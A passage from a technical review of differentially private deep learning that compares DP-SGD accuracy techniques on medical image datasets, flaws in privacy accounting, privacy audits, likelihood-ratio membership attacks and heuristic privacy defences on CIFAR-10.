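|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 55.2% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
| Best normalisation | 68.3% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Batch size of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 66.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
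| Weight standardisation | 69.0% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Several augmented copies per image | 69.2% | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| Weight averaging | 68.1% | 82.2% | 66.7% |

Normalisation is the most dependable part of the recipe. Across both medical datasets and all the models, the best form of normalisation raised the AUC in 12 of 14 cases and lowered it slightly in the other two, both on CheXpert. The gains on EyePACS ranged from 1.7 to 9.3 points.

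On EyePACS with ScatterNet features, data normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the whole training set, reached 66.4%, compared with 63.7% for the best group normalisation. On CheXpert, group normalisation was slightly ahead. Data normalisation uses some of the privacy budget because it has to estimate the means and variances privately. Mokhtari and colleagues observe that it did best for models with large gradients, where the search had also picked the largest available clipping norm. They suggest that it keeps large gradients under control when clipping would otherwise distort them.

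Larger batches raised the AUC of five of the seven models on CheXpert but mostly lowered it on EyePACS. Mokhtari and colleagues attribute the drop on EyePACS to the fixed number of passes over the data. With a batch size of 4,096, 20 passes amount to about 1,100 steps on CheXpert but only about 170 on EyePACS, whereas De and colleagues used 2,468 steps on CIFAR-10. With ScatterNet features, larger batches did help on EyePACS when training ran for more passes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against large batches when training also runs for enough steps.

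### Augmented copies on X-rays and retinal photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues averaged gradients over four or eight copies of each image, made with padding, crops and flips. They conclude that this generally helps on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.

Some of the published changes are large, but augmentation probably didn't cause them. For a linear classifier on features from CLIPA, a version of CLIP, the AUC on EyePACS fell from 73.0% in the best earlier run to 68.4% with augmentation. Increasing the batch size alone lowered it to 68.5%, which suggests the augmented runs also used the larger batch. The table below therefore compares the augmented runs with unaugmented runs at a batch size of 4,096.

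| Features and classifier | CheXpert, without | CheXpert, with copies | EyePACS, without | EyePACS, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet, convolutional | 82.11% | 81.41% | 65.81% | 65.69% |
| CLIP B/16, linear | 78.42% | 78.65% | 68.95% | 69.04% |
| CLIP B/16, two-layer | 78.86% | 78.97% | 69.16% | 69.24% |
| CLIP G/14, linear | 81.76% | 82.04% | 71.59% | 71.45% |
| CLIP G/14, two-layer | 81.04% | 81.06% | 73.07% | 73.07% |
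| CLIPA G/14, linear | 80.17% | 80.38% | 68.50% | 68.37% |
| CLIPA G/14, two-layer | 80.40% | 80.75% | 72.17% | 72.04% |

In this comparison, augmentation had practically no effect on EyePACS. On CheXpert, it raised the CLIP models' AUC by at most 0.35 points and lowered the ScatterNet model's AUC by 0.7 points.

The choice of model may explain this better than the type of image. Even on CIFAR-10, averaging over augmented copies added only 0.2 to 0.3 points to these models, compared with 7.2 for De and colleagues' 40-layer network. A small classifier on fixed features can't learn new image features from them. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest trying augmentations designed for each dataset.

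Medical researchers have little other evidence. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found only two studies that used augmentation under DP-SGD, both with basic geometric changes. Most of the other studies avoided augmentation or didn't mention it. The review attributes this to the fear that augmentation makes gradients more variable, and calls for controlled experiments. Averaging over augmented copies is meant to solve that problem.

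### Other methods on medical data

DP-RandP, the best method on CIFAR-10 without public images, loses much of its lead over ScatterNet features on medical data. Mokhtari and colleagues trained linear classifiers on both sets of features. At ε = 1, DP-RandP's features scored 61.6% on EyePACS, compared with 59.8% for ScatterNet's, and 76.8% on CheXpert, compared with 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, the full DP-RandP method beats ScatterNet features by 12 points. The medical comparison omitted DP-RandP's last stage, which trains the whole network on the private images, so it may understate the method's accuracy.

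NoiseCurve kept its lead on ChestX-ray14, another set of chest X-rays. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer, which reached an AUC of 64.5% with NoiseCurve at ε = 8, compared with 62.6% with DP-BandMF and 59.2% with DP-SGD. All six NoiseCurve runs beat every run of the other methods. But the network reached 73.6% without privacy, and at ε = 1 and ε = 2 all three methods were no better than guessing. The batches held only 150 images, so a better-tuned DP-SGD baseline might close much of the gap.

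Pre-training brings larger gains, especially when the public images resemble the private ones. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares networks that start from different pre-trained weights. At an ε of about 8, the AUC was 76.6% with pre-training on ImageNet, 77.4% with DINOv3 (a general-purpose image model), and 85.8% with pre-training on MIMIC (a collection of chest X-rays). The choice of starting weights mattered far less in non-private training, where the three AUCs were within 1.2 points of one another.

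*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 100 private runs on chest X-rays. Starting from weights pre-trained in the same domain may also reduce the privacy budget used. In runs on CheXpert with a limit of ε = 9 and the same noise and sampling rate, the networks pre-trained on X-rays used an ε of 3.2 and 4.6, while the others used 8.7 to 9.0. This reduction was not consistent in the two smaller datasets with comparable figures.

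One claim about fairness has also failed to generalise. An earlier study suggested that DP-SGD need not widen performance gaps between groups of people if the trainer tunes its settings directly on private models. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four tabular and two image datasets, mostly at ε = 5. Such tuning did not reliably remove the extra gaps, though it could balance accuracy and fairness better than settings copied from non-private training. The chest X-ray models of Berrada and colleagues did not show wider gaps, but they were large pre-trained networks that nearly matched non-private accuracy, whereas Demelius and colleagues trained small networks with batches of at most 512. Fairness may therefore depend on how much accuracy the private model loses overall.

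### Which techniques have support beyond CIFAR-10

The table weighs the evidence for each technique, including the experiments on ImageNet and on language models.

| Technique | Evidence outside CIFAR-10 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation within each image or over the dataset | Higher AUC in 12 of 14 medical comparisons | Broad |
| Public pre-training | Large gains on ImageNet, smaller ones on X-rays and retinal photographs | Broad, but depends on the domain |
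| Large batches | Gains on ImageNet and in language models; mixed on medical images with few steps | Broad, given enough steps |
| Blending copies of one image | Small gains on several photographic and satellite datasets, all from one group | Moderate |
| Correlated noise shaped by curvature | Gains on chest X-rays and sentence pairs, over weak baselines | Moderate |
| Weight averaging | A shorter window helped in simulated ImageNet runs; mixed on medical images | Limited |
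| Averaging over augmented copies | Little or no gain on medical images; ImageNet tests changed the type of augmentation too | Mainly CIFAR-10 |
| Weight standardisation | Gained 0.6 points on CheXpert and lost 0.4 on EyePACS, with one model | Mainly CIFAR-10 |
| Normalising after ReLU | None in these studies | CIFAR-10 only |

Support for augmented copies is weak more because suitable experiments are lacking than because evidence counts against the technique. On CIFAR-10 the gain is large, and a separate team has reproduced it in different software. A direct test on medical images would compare Wide-ResNets trained from random weights with and without 16 copies per image, using large batches and enough steps. Neither Bao and Bindschaedler nor Mokhtari and colleagues ran that test.

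## Whether the guarantee and the measured leakage really stay the same

Averaging over augmented copies leaves ε unchanged if the training run matches the accountant's assumptions. Many runs don't match them, so their stated ε may be wrong with or without augmentation. Even a correct ε is only an upper limit on leakage, so two models with the same ε can leak different amounts.

### Shuffled batches

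The accountant assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset once per pass and cuts it into batches of equal size. Equal batches suit hardware that needs inputs of a fixed shape, and shuffling avoids random access to datasets too large for memory. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues described shuffling as the practical method but assumed random sampling because it made the analysis easier.

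Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared the two for one pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with random sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling is hardly more private than reading the data in a fixed order, which gives an ε of about 11.0.

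The equal batch sizes help the attacker. Suppose a network has a single weight, C is 1 and each batch holds ten examples. The target's gradient is +1 and all the others are −1. A batch without the target then sums to −10, while the target's batch sums to −8. If a blank record takes the target's place, that batch sums to −9. In both cases one batch has a different sum from the rest, and the attacker can search for it. Under random sampling, whether one example is in a batch doesn't affect which others are, so the other gradients don't reveal its position.

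The recipes for CIFAR-10 use a higher σ but make many more passes. Shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order, for which the exact ε is easy to calculate. For De and colleagues' 16-layer settings at ε = 8, with σ = 3 and about 200 passes, a fixed order gives an ε of about 31. With shuffled batches, the true ε could be well below 31, but the usual accountant would not prove that it was 8.

This mismatch doesn't bias a comparison between runs with and without augmented copies if σ, the batch size and the number of steps are the same, but it makes the ε reported to users unreliable. Opacus offers random sampling, so the problem is avoidable for datasets that fit in memory.

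### Dividing the noisy sum

After adding noise, DP-SGD divides the sum by the expected batch size, qN. The usual proof treats this division as post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, object that N depends on whether the target is in the data. Adding one example makes the divisor slightly larger, which makes the noise in the averaged gradient slightly smaller, and an attacker may be able to detect the difference.

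The standard deviation of the noise changes by about one part in N. An attacker who can isolate the noise can estimate its standard deviation from n weights with a relative error of about 1/√(2n). The change is therefore about √(2n)/N standard errors in one step and √(2nT)/N over T steps. For 8.9 million weights, 50,000 images and 2,500 steps, this rough calculation gives about 4.2 standard errors. In the worst case, the attacker could then tell the two datasets apart about 98% of the time from the size of the noise alone.

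Wang and colleagues calculate that in some cases an attacker who misses half of the members wrongly identifies fewer than 20% of non-members as members in a single step, whereas the uncorrected analysis gives a figure above 40%. By the estimate above, a correction this large would require a dataset of fewer than about 2,000 examples for a network with 1.49 million weights. They also report a noticeable gap for all 60,000 MNIST images, but there the estimate gives only 0.03 standard errors per step.

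Their attacks on four published methods, including Tramèr and Boneh's ScatterNet method, all found more leakage than the claimed guarantee allows. However, these tests covered only single steps on datasets of four or five examples, so they confirm that the flaw exists but don't show how much it matters in ordinary training.

The trainer can avoid this problem by choosing the divisor in advance and keeping it the same whether or not the target is present. Division is then post-processing, and Wang and colleagues prove that no correction is needed when both datasets have the same divisor. The problem also disappears under the definition that Chua and colleagues use, in which a blank record replaces the missing example, so N stays the same.

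Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size, qN, down to a whole number. Adding one example usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, but for some dataset sizes it raises the value by one. The relative change in the noise is then about 1/(qN) instead of 1/N, and this larger change is easier to detect. Dividing by the number of examples drawn for a batch also makes the divisor depend on the data.

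### The privacy cost of tuning

Researchers usually leave the hyperparameter search out of the privacy budget. The chosen settings depend on the private data, so they can reveal something about it. If a trainer runs an algorithm k times, each with privacy parameter ε and δ = 0, and releases the best model, simple composition gives a total of kε, so a search over 50 settings at ε = 1 each would have a total of ε = 50.

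Liu and Talwar found a tuning procedure that loses much less privacy. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines it in detail. The trainer draws the number of runs from a geometric distribution, picks each run's settings at random from a fixed list, and releases only the best model. If every run satisfies ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), the whole search satisfies 3ε-differential privacy, regardless of the average number of runs.

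Xiang and colleagues construct an example in which the search's ε really is almost three times that of a single run. Each run has ε = 1 and produces result A, B or C, ranked from worst to best. On one dataset, B has a probability of 0.27% and C of 10%. On a neighbouring dataset, B has a probability of 0.1% and C of 27%. The search makes 1,000 runs on average and releases B only if B appears and C never does. The probability of this is roughly proportional to B's probability divided by the square of C's. B's probability is higher on the first dataset by a factor of e^ε, or about 2.7, and C's is lower by the same factor. The search is therefore about 19 times as likely to release B on the first dataset, which corresponds to an ε of 2.96.

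The loss of privacy appears to be smaller for DP-SGD. Xiang and colleagues measured how much complete searches leaked by attacking them. In the tests below, the attacker could insert a gradient of their choice and see every step of the winning run. The worst case also used an otherwise empty dataset and let the attacker decide how to select the winner.

| ε of one run | General limit for the search | Leakage found, normal selection | Leakage found, worst case |
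|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.59 | 1.0–1.4 | 2.1–2.4 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.9–2.1 | 4.3–4.7 |

In the worst case, the hyperparameter search leaked more than the ε of a single run permits, so reporting only that ε is not rigorous. With normal training data and selection, the measured leakage stayed well below that limit. This suggests that tuning usually adds little leakage but doesn't prove it, because a weak attack would also detect little. Applying the same attack to a single run would show more directly how much leakage tuning adds.

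The formal remedy also requires a selection score that doesn't depend on the private data. De and colleagues added their validation images to the final training set, so the 3ε rule would not cover their search as they ran it. A public validation set would avoid this problem.

### Measuring leakage with an audit

The accountant gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. The auditor trains many models with a chosen example, called a canary, and many without it. An attack then guesses which models saw the canary. Differential privacy limits the TPR at any given FPR, so the attack's success implies

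ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If the attack detects the canary in half of the models trained on it and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, ε must be at least 3.9. If this lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the guarantee is false.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. Even if an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, its true false-positive rate could be almost 0.4%, so the auditor can't show with 95% confidence that ε is above about 5.6.

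*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by using the fact that DP-SGD's noise is Gaussian. It estimates how far the canary shifts the noise and calculates the probability of rare outcomes from that shift, instead of waiting for them to occur. In one test, 1,000 observations gave a bound that had otherwise required 100 million. If the attacker sees every update, each training step provides an observation, so two training runs are enough.

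They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet to about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, in line with De and colleagues' results. The attacker inserted a gradient of length C that affected a single weight, then looked for it in each update. The audit gave a lower bound on ε of 7.09, or 5.80 with a different statistical method. The accountant's ε seemed close to the real leakage against an attacker this powerful.

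Audits can also expose programming errors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately clipped the gradient after averaging over the batch. The program reported ε = 1.27, but the audit showed that ε was above 35. This mistake can also happen when training with augmented copies, because the code has to average gradients over the copies of each image before clipping, and average over different images only afterward.

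### What audits show about augmented copies

Nasr and colleagues also varied the number of augmented copies, K, and found no clear trend in the lower bound on ε. This is expected from the privacy proof, since the sensitivity doesn't depend on K.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much the model reveals about a real photograph. In the standard audit, the attacker supplies a canary gradient that already has the maximum length C, so averaging over copies can't make it easier to detect. A real photograph's gradient may be shorter or change direction between copies, so the number of copies, K, could raise or lower the leakage.

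Averaging before clipping can lengthen an image's contribution without adding noise, so the image may leave a stronger trace, though still within the limit. But augmentation also narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, and many membership attacks rely on that gap, so they may become less effective. Attacking the final models of runs that differ only in K, with real images as canaries, would show which effect is stronger.

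### Selection bias in audits

Many published audits also overstate their lower bounds. An attack scores each model and classifies it as trained on the canary if the score passes a threshold. Auditors often try many thresholds and report the highest bound without correcting for the search, so that bound is partly due to chance.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured this effect on simulated data with a known correct answer. At 95% confidence, a lower bound should be too high in at most 5% of audits. The bound was too high in up to 19.4% of audits that used the best-looking threshold. Larger samples made the error more frequent.

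They then repeated several earlier audits with valid statistics. For the audits that had chosen the threshold this way, the best valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. The table shows the results for Nasr and colleagues' method on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 16 repetitions.

| Accountant's ε | Original lower bound | Best valid lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
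| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

The corrected bounds are consistent with a true leakage well below the accountant's ε, even when the attacker sees every step. They don't show that the leakage is that low, because the corrections are conservative. In the simulations, the corrected bound was too high in fewer than 0.5% of audits.

The original bounds at ε = 8 also had a standard deviation of about 1.0 between repetitions. With this much variation, an audit of augmented training could easily miss a small effect of K. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a form of cross-validation as a default. The auditor chooses the threshold on one part of the scores, computes the bound on the rest, and repeats this for each part at a stricter confidence level.

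### What the final model reveals

The accountant assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. This can happen in federated learning, where many parties train a model together, but most outsiders see only the finished model. To test an attacker who sees only the finished model, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 Wide-ResNets with a blank or mislabelled canary image and 1,000 without it. At a guarantee of ε = 8, the audit's lower bound on ε was only about 1.6. The attack could detect large leaks, since similar audits gave bounds between 23 and 41 when they clipped the gradients but added no noise.

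Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, explain the difference with a simplified model. They assume that the loss is linear in the weights, so the canary's gradient is the same at every step. The final weights then reveal only the sum of the canary's contributions and the noise. In units of C, the attacker has to distinguish

Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T)

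The binomial term is the number of batches that contain the canary, and N(0, σ²T) is the total noise from T steps. With De and colleagues' 16-layer settings at ε = 8, the canary enters about 202 batches and the total noise has a standard deviation of about 149. The canary therefore shifts the sum by about 1.4 standard deviations. An attacker who sees every update has the same total signal but can also examine the steps separately, only some of which contain the canary, a pattern that the sum hides.

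Steinke and colleagues compared this estimate with the accountant's ε and with attacks on the final model. The table shows their results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Batch size | Accuracy | Accountant's ε | ε under the linear assumption | Lower bound from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 79.5% | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 79.9% | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 78.2% | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

Accuracy and measured leakage hardly changed with the batch size, while the accountant's ε rose from 8 to 14. Fine-tuning Gemma 2, a language model, produced the same pattern. The accountant's ε rose from 8 to 26 as the batch size fell from 2,048 to 512, but the attack's lower bound on ε stayed between 2.0 and 2.1. Large batches help prove a small ε, but they may do little to protect against someone who sees only the final model.

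A trainer can use the linear estimate to predict the outcome of an audit, but not to claim a stronger guarantee than the accountant's ε. Steinke and colleagues built a network and a malicious dataset that make the final weights store a record of every training step. An attack on this final model found as much leakage as the standard analysis allows. They consider such a case very unlikely in practice, but it rules out a general proof that hiding the intermediate steps makes DP-SGD more private.

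### Choosing settings when ε is the same

Models trained with different hyperparameters can leak different amounts at the same ε, which is called empirical privacy variance. The batch sizes McKenna and colleagues compared at ε = 8 are a theoretical example.

The audits by Nasr and colleagues also suggest that more accurate networks leak more, although they varied more than the hyperparameters. At ε = 8, attacks on the final model found much less leakage from a small convolutional network than from the Wide-ResNet, which was much more accurate. When the training data were random images with random labels, which offer nothing general to learn, the attacks found no leakage. When the attacker could see every training step, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet leaked slightly more than a 16-layer one. The more accurate networks may leak more because they learn more from each example, but these comparisons can't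 separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of architecture, batch size and data.

Choosing settings by accuracy alone is therefore risky. Every candidate satisfies the same formal limit on leakage, but the search does not measure how close each one comes to it. If learning more from each example also increases leakage, the search will tend to select models that leak more. Some of the accuracy gained from better training techniques could then come from additional leakage that ε permits.

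A trainer can reduce this risk by comparing the candidates' guarantees at several values of δ and estimating their final-model leakage under the linear assumption. Both calculations need only σ, q and the number of steps, so they use no privacy budget. If several settings are about equally accurate, the trainer can audit the final models to help choose between them. Those models depend on the private data, so this choice is part of the hyperparameter search and adds to its privacy loss.

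## Five heuristic defences compared with a tuned DP-SGD

A model trained with DP-SGD may still leak little in practice when its ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. This matters when choosing between DP-SGD and heuristic defences, which lack a meaningful proof but are meant to stop realistic attacks while losing less accuracy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five heuristic defences on CIFAR-10 against a DP-SGD baseline that used the techniques for recovering accuracy. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the defences' leakage by a factor of about ten. None of the five was competitive with the baseline, even though the baseline's ε was far too large to guarantee anything.

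### The five defences

The five defences try to remove or hide the signal that most membership attacks use, a network's higher confidence on its training examples.

HAMP trains the network on softened labels, such as "mostly cat" instead of "cat", and rewards less confident predictions. When someone queries the trained model, HAMP also replaces its confidence scores with low ones that rank the classes in the same order.

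RelaxLoss sets a target above zero for the training loss. Once the loss falls below the target, training alternates between raising it and spreading the probability not assigned to the correct class evenly over the other classes.

SELENA trains many sub-models on overlapping subsets of the data, so that each example is left out of several sub-models' training sets. Those sub-models label the example, and a final model learns from these labels instead of the original ones.

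Data-free distillation trains one network on the private images and trains a generator to produce artificial ones. A second network learns to copy the first network's outputs on the artificial images. The defence releases only this second network, which is never trained directly on the private images.

Self-supervised learning first trains a network on the private images without their labels, for example by teaching it to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph. A simple classifier then learns the labels from the network's features. Researchers developed this method for reasons other than privacy, but a network trained without labels has less opportunity to memorise them.

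### Why average leakage misleads

Aerni and colleagues show that an attack's average success over a dataset can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Their example is a "name and shame" algorithm that publishes one training example in full and reveals nothing about the others. With 50,000 training examples, an attacker identifies one member with certainty and has to guess about the other 49,999. Guessing at an FPR of 0.1% finds 0.1% of those members, so the attack's TPR over the whole dataset is about 0.102%, and the algorithm looks almost perfectly private by this measure.

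The conference poster for *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* gives a less extreme example. One defence leaks 2% of the data on average, including 2% of yours. Another looks twice as private because it leaks only 1% on average, but that 1% includes all of your data.

Real networks behave similarly. Aerni and colleagues measured an attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 4% across the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed example. Carlini and colleagues had recommended measuring the TPR at a low FPR, but this is still an average over all members and can hide the most exposed ones. Differential privacy limits the leakage of every example, so a comparison with DP-SGD should also measure leakage for the most exposed examples.

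### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Aerni and colleagues used LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which judges each example against its own history. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, some with the example in question and some without it. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it assigns to the example's label and converts it into a score:

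s = log(p / (1 − p))

The conversion makes the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one such distribution to the shadow models trained with the example, with mean m₁ and standard deviation d₁, and another to those trained without it, with m₀ and d₀. The evidence for membership is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at the target model's score:

(s − m₀)² / (2d₀²) − (s − m₁)² / (2d₁²) + log(d₀/d₁)

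Suppose a photograph of a frog carries the wrong label "truck". Shadow models trained without it typically give "truck" a probability of 2%, which is a score of −3.9, and those trained with it typically give 60%, which is a score of 0.4. Let the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives "truck" a probability of 30%, its score is −0.85, and the formula gives 3.8. That score is about 47 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not.

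For an ordinary frog image with the right label, shadow models give that label 99% confidence if they weren't trained on the image and 99.5% if they were, and the target model gives it 99.3%. The ratio is about 1.01, which is practically no evidence that the image was in the training set. An attack that looked only for high confidence would rank this frog well above the first as a likely training example.

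LiRA has an offline version that uses only shadow models trained without the example. It measures how unusual the target model's score would be for such a model. The attacker doesn't have to train new models for each example, but the attack is usually weaker than the online version.

### 64 models and 500 canaries

Measuring the leakage of a single example directly would take thousands of training runs. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker makes on average one false positive per thousand models trained without the example, so even a thousand such models would give a very rough estimate.

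Aerni and colleagues instead inserted 500 canaries and trained 64 models for each defence, with each canary in half of them. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about members. An FPR of 0.1% therefore allows 16 false positives among the 16,000 guesses about non-members. The reported leakage is the share of the 16,000 guesses about members that the attack gets right at this threshold. The 64 models can also serve as one another's shadow models, which reduces the computation needed.

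With only 16 false accusations, the threshold would be uncertain by about 25% even if guesses about the same canary or model were independent, which they are not. This is precise enough to detect tenfold differences in leakage but not small ones.

The method works only if the canaries are about as exposed as the most vulnerable real examples. A mislabelled image is a natural choice, because a network can predict the wrong label only by memorising it. But the protocol in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* calls for canaries that suit each defence. In SELENA, for example, the final model learns each image's label from sub-models that never saw that image. They will mostly predict "frog" for a mislabelled frog, so the wrong label barely reaches the final model. Two nearly identical frogs with the same wrong label would be a harder test, because a sub-model that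 saw one of them could pass the wrong label on to the other. Under self-supervised learning, a wrong label affects only the final classifier, so an unusual image may be a better test of what the rest of the network has memorised.

The attack also has to suit the defence. An attacker who knows that the target uses HAMP can train the shadow models with HAMP too, and so learn how outputs for members and non-members differ under the defence. HAMP lowers the confidence scores but preserves the order of the classes, so an attacker can still see how highly the model ranks a canary's wrong label. An attack designed for undefended models may miss such signals and make a defence look stronger than it is.

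Mislabelled images are less certain to be the worst case for DP-SGD. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) audited networks trained with De and colleagues' recipe and found that changing the canaries' labels did not raise the lower bound on ε. If some other kind of image is more exposed under DP-SGD, a comparison based on mislabelled images would understate DP-SGD's privacy leakage. However, that audit used a different attack on a single training run, so its result is only a reason to try several kinds of canaries.

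### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

Earlier papers on heuristic defences often compared them with DP-SGD models that were much less accurate, which made it easy to claim that the defences balanced accuracy and privacy better. Aerni and colleagues instead chose the noise so that DP-SGD roughly matched the defences' accuracy, ignored the resulting ε, and measured the leakage with the same kind of attack.

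The baseline is a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, four times as wide as the basic version, with group normalisation, weight averaging and gradients averaged over K = 8 augmented copies of each image. Aerni and colleagues trained it at two noise levels, which gave ε values of about 3,558 and about 1.8·10⁸.

Neither number usefully limits an attack. With ε = 3,558, adding one example to the data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

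De and colleagues' 16-layer network reached 79.5% accuracy at ε = 8, whereas this baseline reached 88.3% at the lower of its two privacy budgets and 91.1% at the higher. The settings differ slightly, so the baseline's weaker privacy guarantee may not explain the whole gain.

### Accuracy and leakage

The table gives test accuracy and the share of canary members that the attack identified at an FPR of 0.1%.

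| Method | Test accuracy | Canaries identified |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.8·10⁸ | 91.1% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | about 92% | 63.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 52.7% |

DP-SGD with the smaller budget is slightly more accurate than HAMP and leaks less than a tenth as much. Even with an ε of 180 million, DP-SGD leaks only a third as much as HAMP and is three points more accurate. Aerni and colleagues also judged RelaxLoss, data-free distillation and self-supervised learning to be worse than the baseline.

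Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and all of them are as exposed as the canaries. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker wrongly identifies 99 people as members. Against DP-SGD at 88.3% accuracy, the attacker also finds 27 real members, so only about one identification in five is correct. Against HAMP, the attacker finds 285 members, and about three identifications in four are correct. Against SELENA, the attacker finds 527, and more than four in five are correct.

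SELENA is the difficult case for the claim that DP-SGD outperforms the heuristic defences. The DP-SGD model with ε ≈ 1.8·10⁸ is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than SELENA and makes about a quarter more errors, but it leaks less than a fifth as much. Most people with sensitive data would probably accept the lower accuracy. However, when Aerni and colleagues tried to bring DP-SGD closer to SELENA's accuracy, it leaked 63.2% at about 92% accuracy, so SELENA was both more accurate and less leaky.

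The leakage of DP-SGD rises sharply at its highest accuracies. Going from 88.3% to 91.1% accuracy raises leakage by 6.8 points, and the next point or so of accuracy raises it by more than 50. A trainer who needs the highest possible accuracy on CIFAR-10 and can tolerate the exposure of unusual examples has a reason to prefer SELENA. But SELENA's leakage is also high at this accuracy, so neither method protects the canaries well.

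### Does the result hold on other datasets?

Results on one dataset are enough to show that the earlier evaluations missed a great deal of leakage, but they are much weaker evidence that DP-SGD is generally the better defence. Researchers have spent years tuning private training on CIFAR-10, and parts of the recipe helped little on medical images. On a dataset where DP-SGD loses more accuracy, it would need even less noise to match a heuristic defence's accuracy, and its privacy advantage could disappear.

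*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, provides a partial check. It tested undefended training, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD on three datasets, using the architectures and training methods of the 2024 comparison and the same protocol of 64 models and 500 mislabelled canaries. One of the datasets, CINIC-10, is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The study removed all CIFAR-10 images from it and kept 50,000 images for training. The table shows the share of canary members that offline LiRA identified at an FPR of 0.1%.

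| Dataset | Undefended | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 91.3% | 78.5% | 4.4% |

RelaxLoss leaks between 5 and 18 times as much as DP-SGD and hardly helps on CIFAR-100, so the ranking isn't specific to CIFAR-10. But Rita and colleagues give no test accuracies and no theoretical ε for these models, so we can't tell from the table whether DP-SGD would still leak less at equal accuracy. All three datasets also contain only tiny photographs of everyday things. As far as these studies show, nobody has published the same comparison with matched accuracies on medical images, text or tabular data.

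### Why an ε in the thousands can still protect

Aerni and colleagues accept that the ε of their DP-SGD baseline gives a vacuous guarantee, and they present the baseline as one more heuristic defence. A sceptic could object that DP-SGD has then lost the only property that set it apart. But the competing methods offer no proof either, so it is fair to compare them all by how much they leak at a given accuracy.

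This answers the objection to the comparison, but a user of such a model still has to rely on the attacks that researchers have tried. A valid proof at a small ε limits every attack, including future ones. At ε = 3,558, a better attack could reveal much more leakage than 2.7% without exceeding the accountant's bound.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theoretical explanation for why a large ε can work in practice. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every training record except the target's. The paper instead considers an attacker who knows only a pool of records, such as those of all the patients of a hospital, half of which were randomly chosen as training data. This attacker doesn't know which of the other records were chosen either, and this uncertainty hides the target's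 influence.

Lowy and colleagues define practical membership privacy with the same kind of inequality as differential privacy, but they average over the random choice of the other records. Its parameter ε′ limits this attacker's chance of being right by the same formula that applies to ε. For the exponential mechanism, which picks one item from a list with probabilities that depend on the data, they found cases where ε′ was ε/75. In those cases, an ε of 7.5 corresponds to an ε′ of 0.1, and the attacker's chance of being right is at most 52.5%.

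This result doesn't extend to the budgets in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Even if the same ratio held for DP-SGD, an ε of 3,558 would give an ε′ of about 47, which is still too large to rule anything out. The attacker in the protocol also knows more than the one in the theory. Rita and colleagues, for instance, train every model on all the images that aren't canaries, so the shadow models share almost their entire training set with the target model. The low measured leakage must therefore have another cause.

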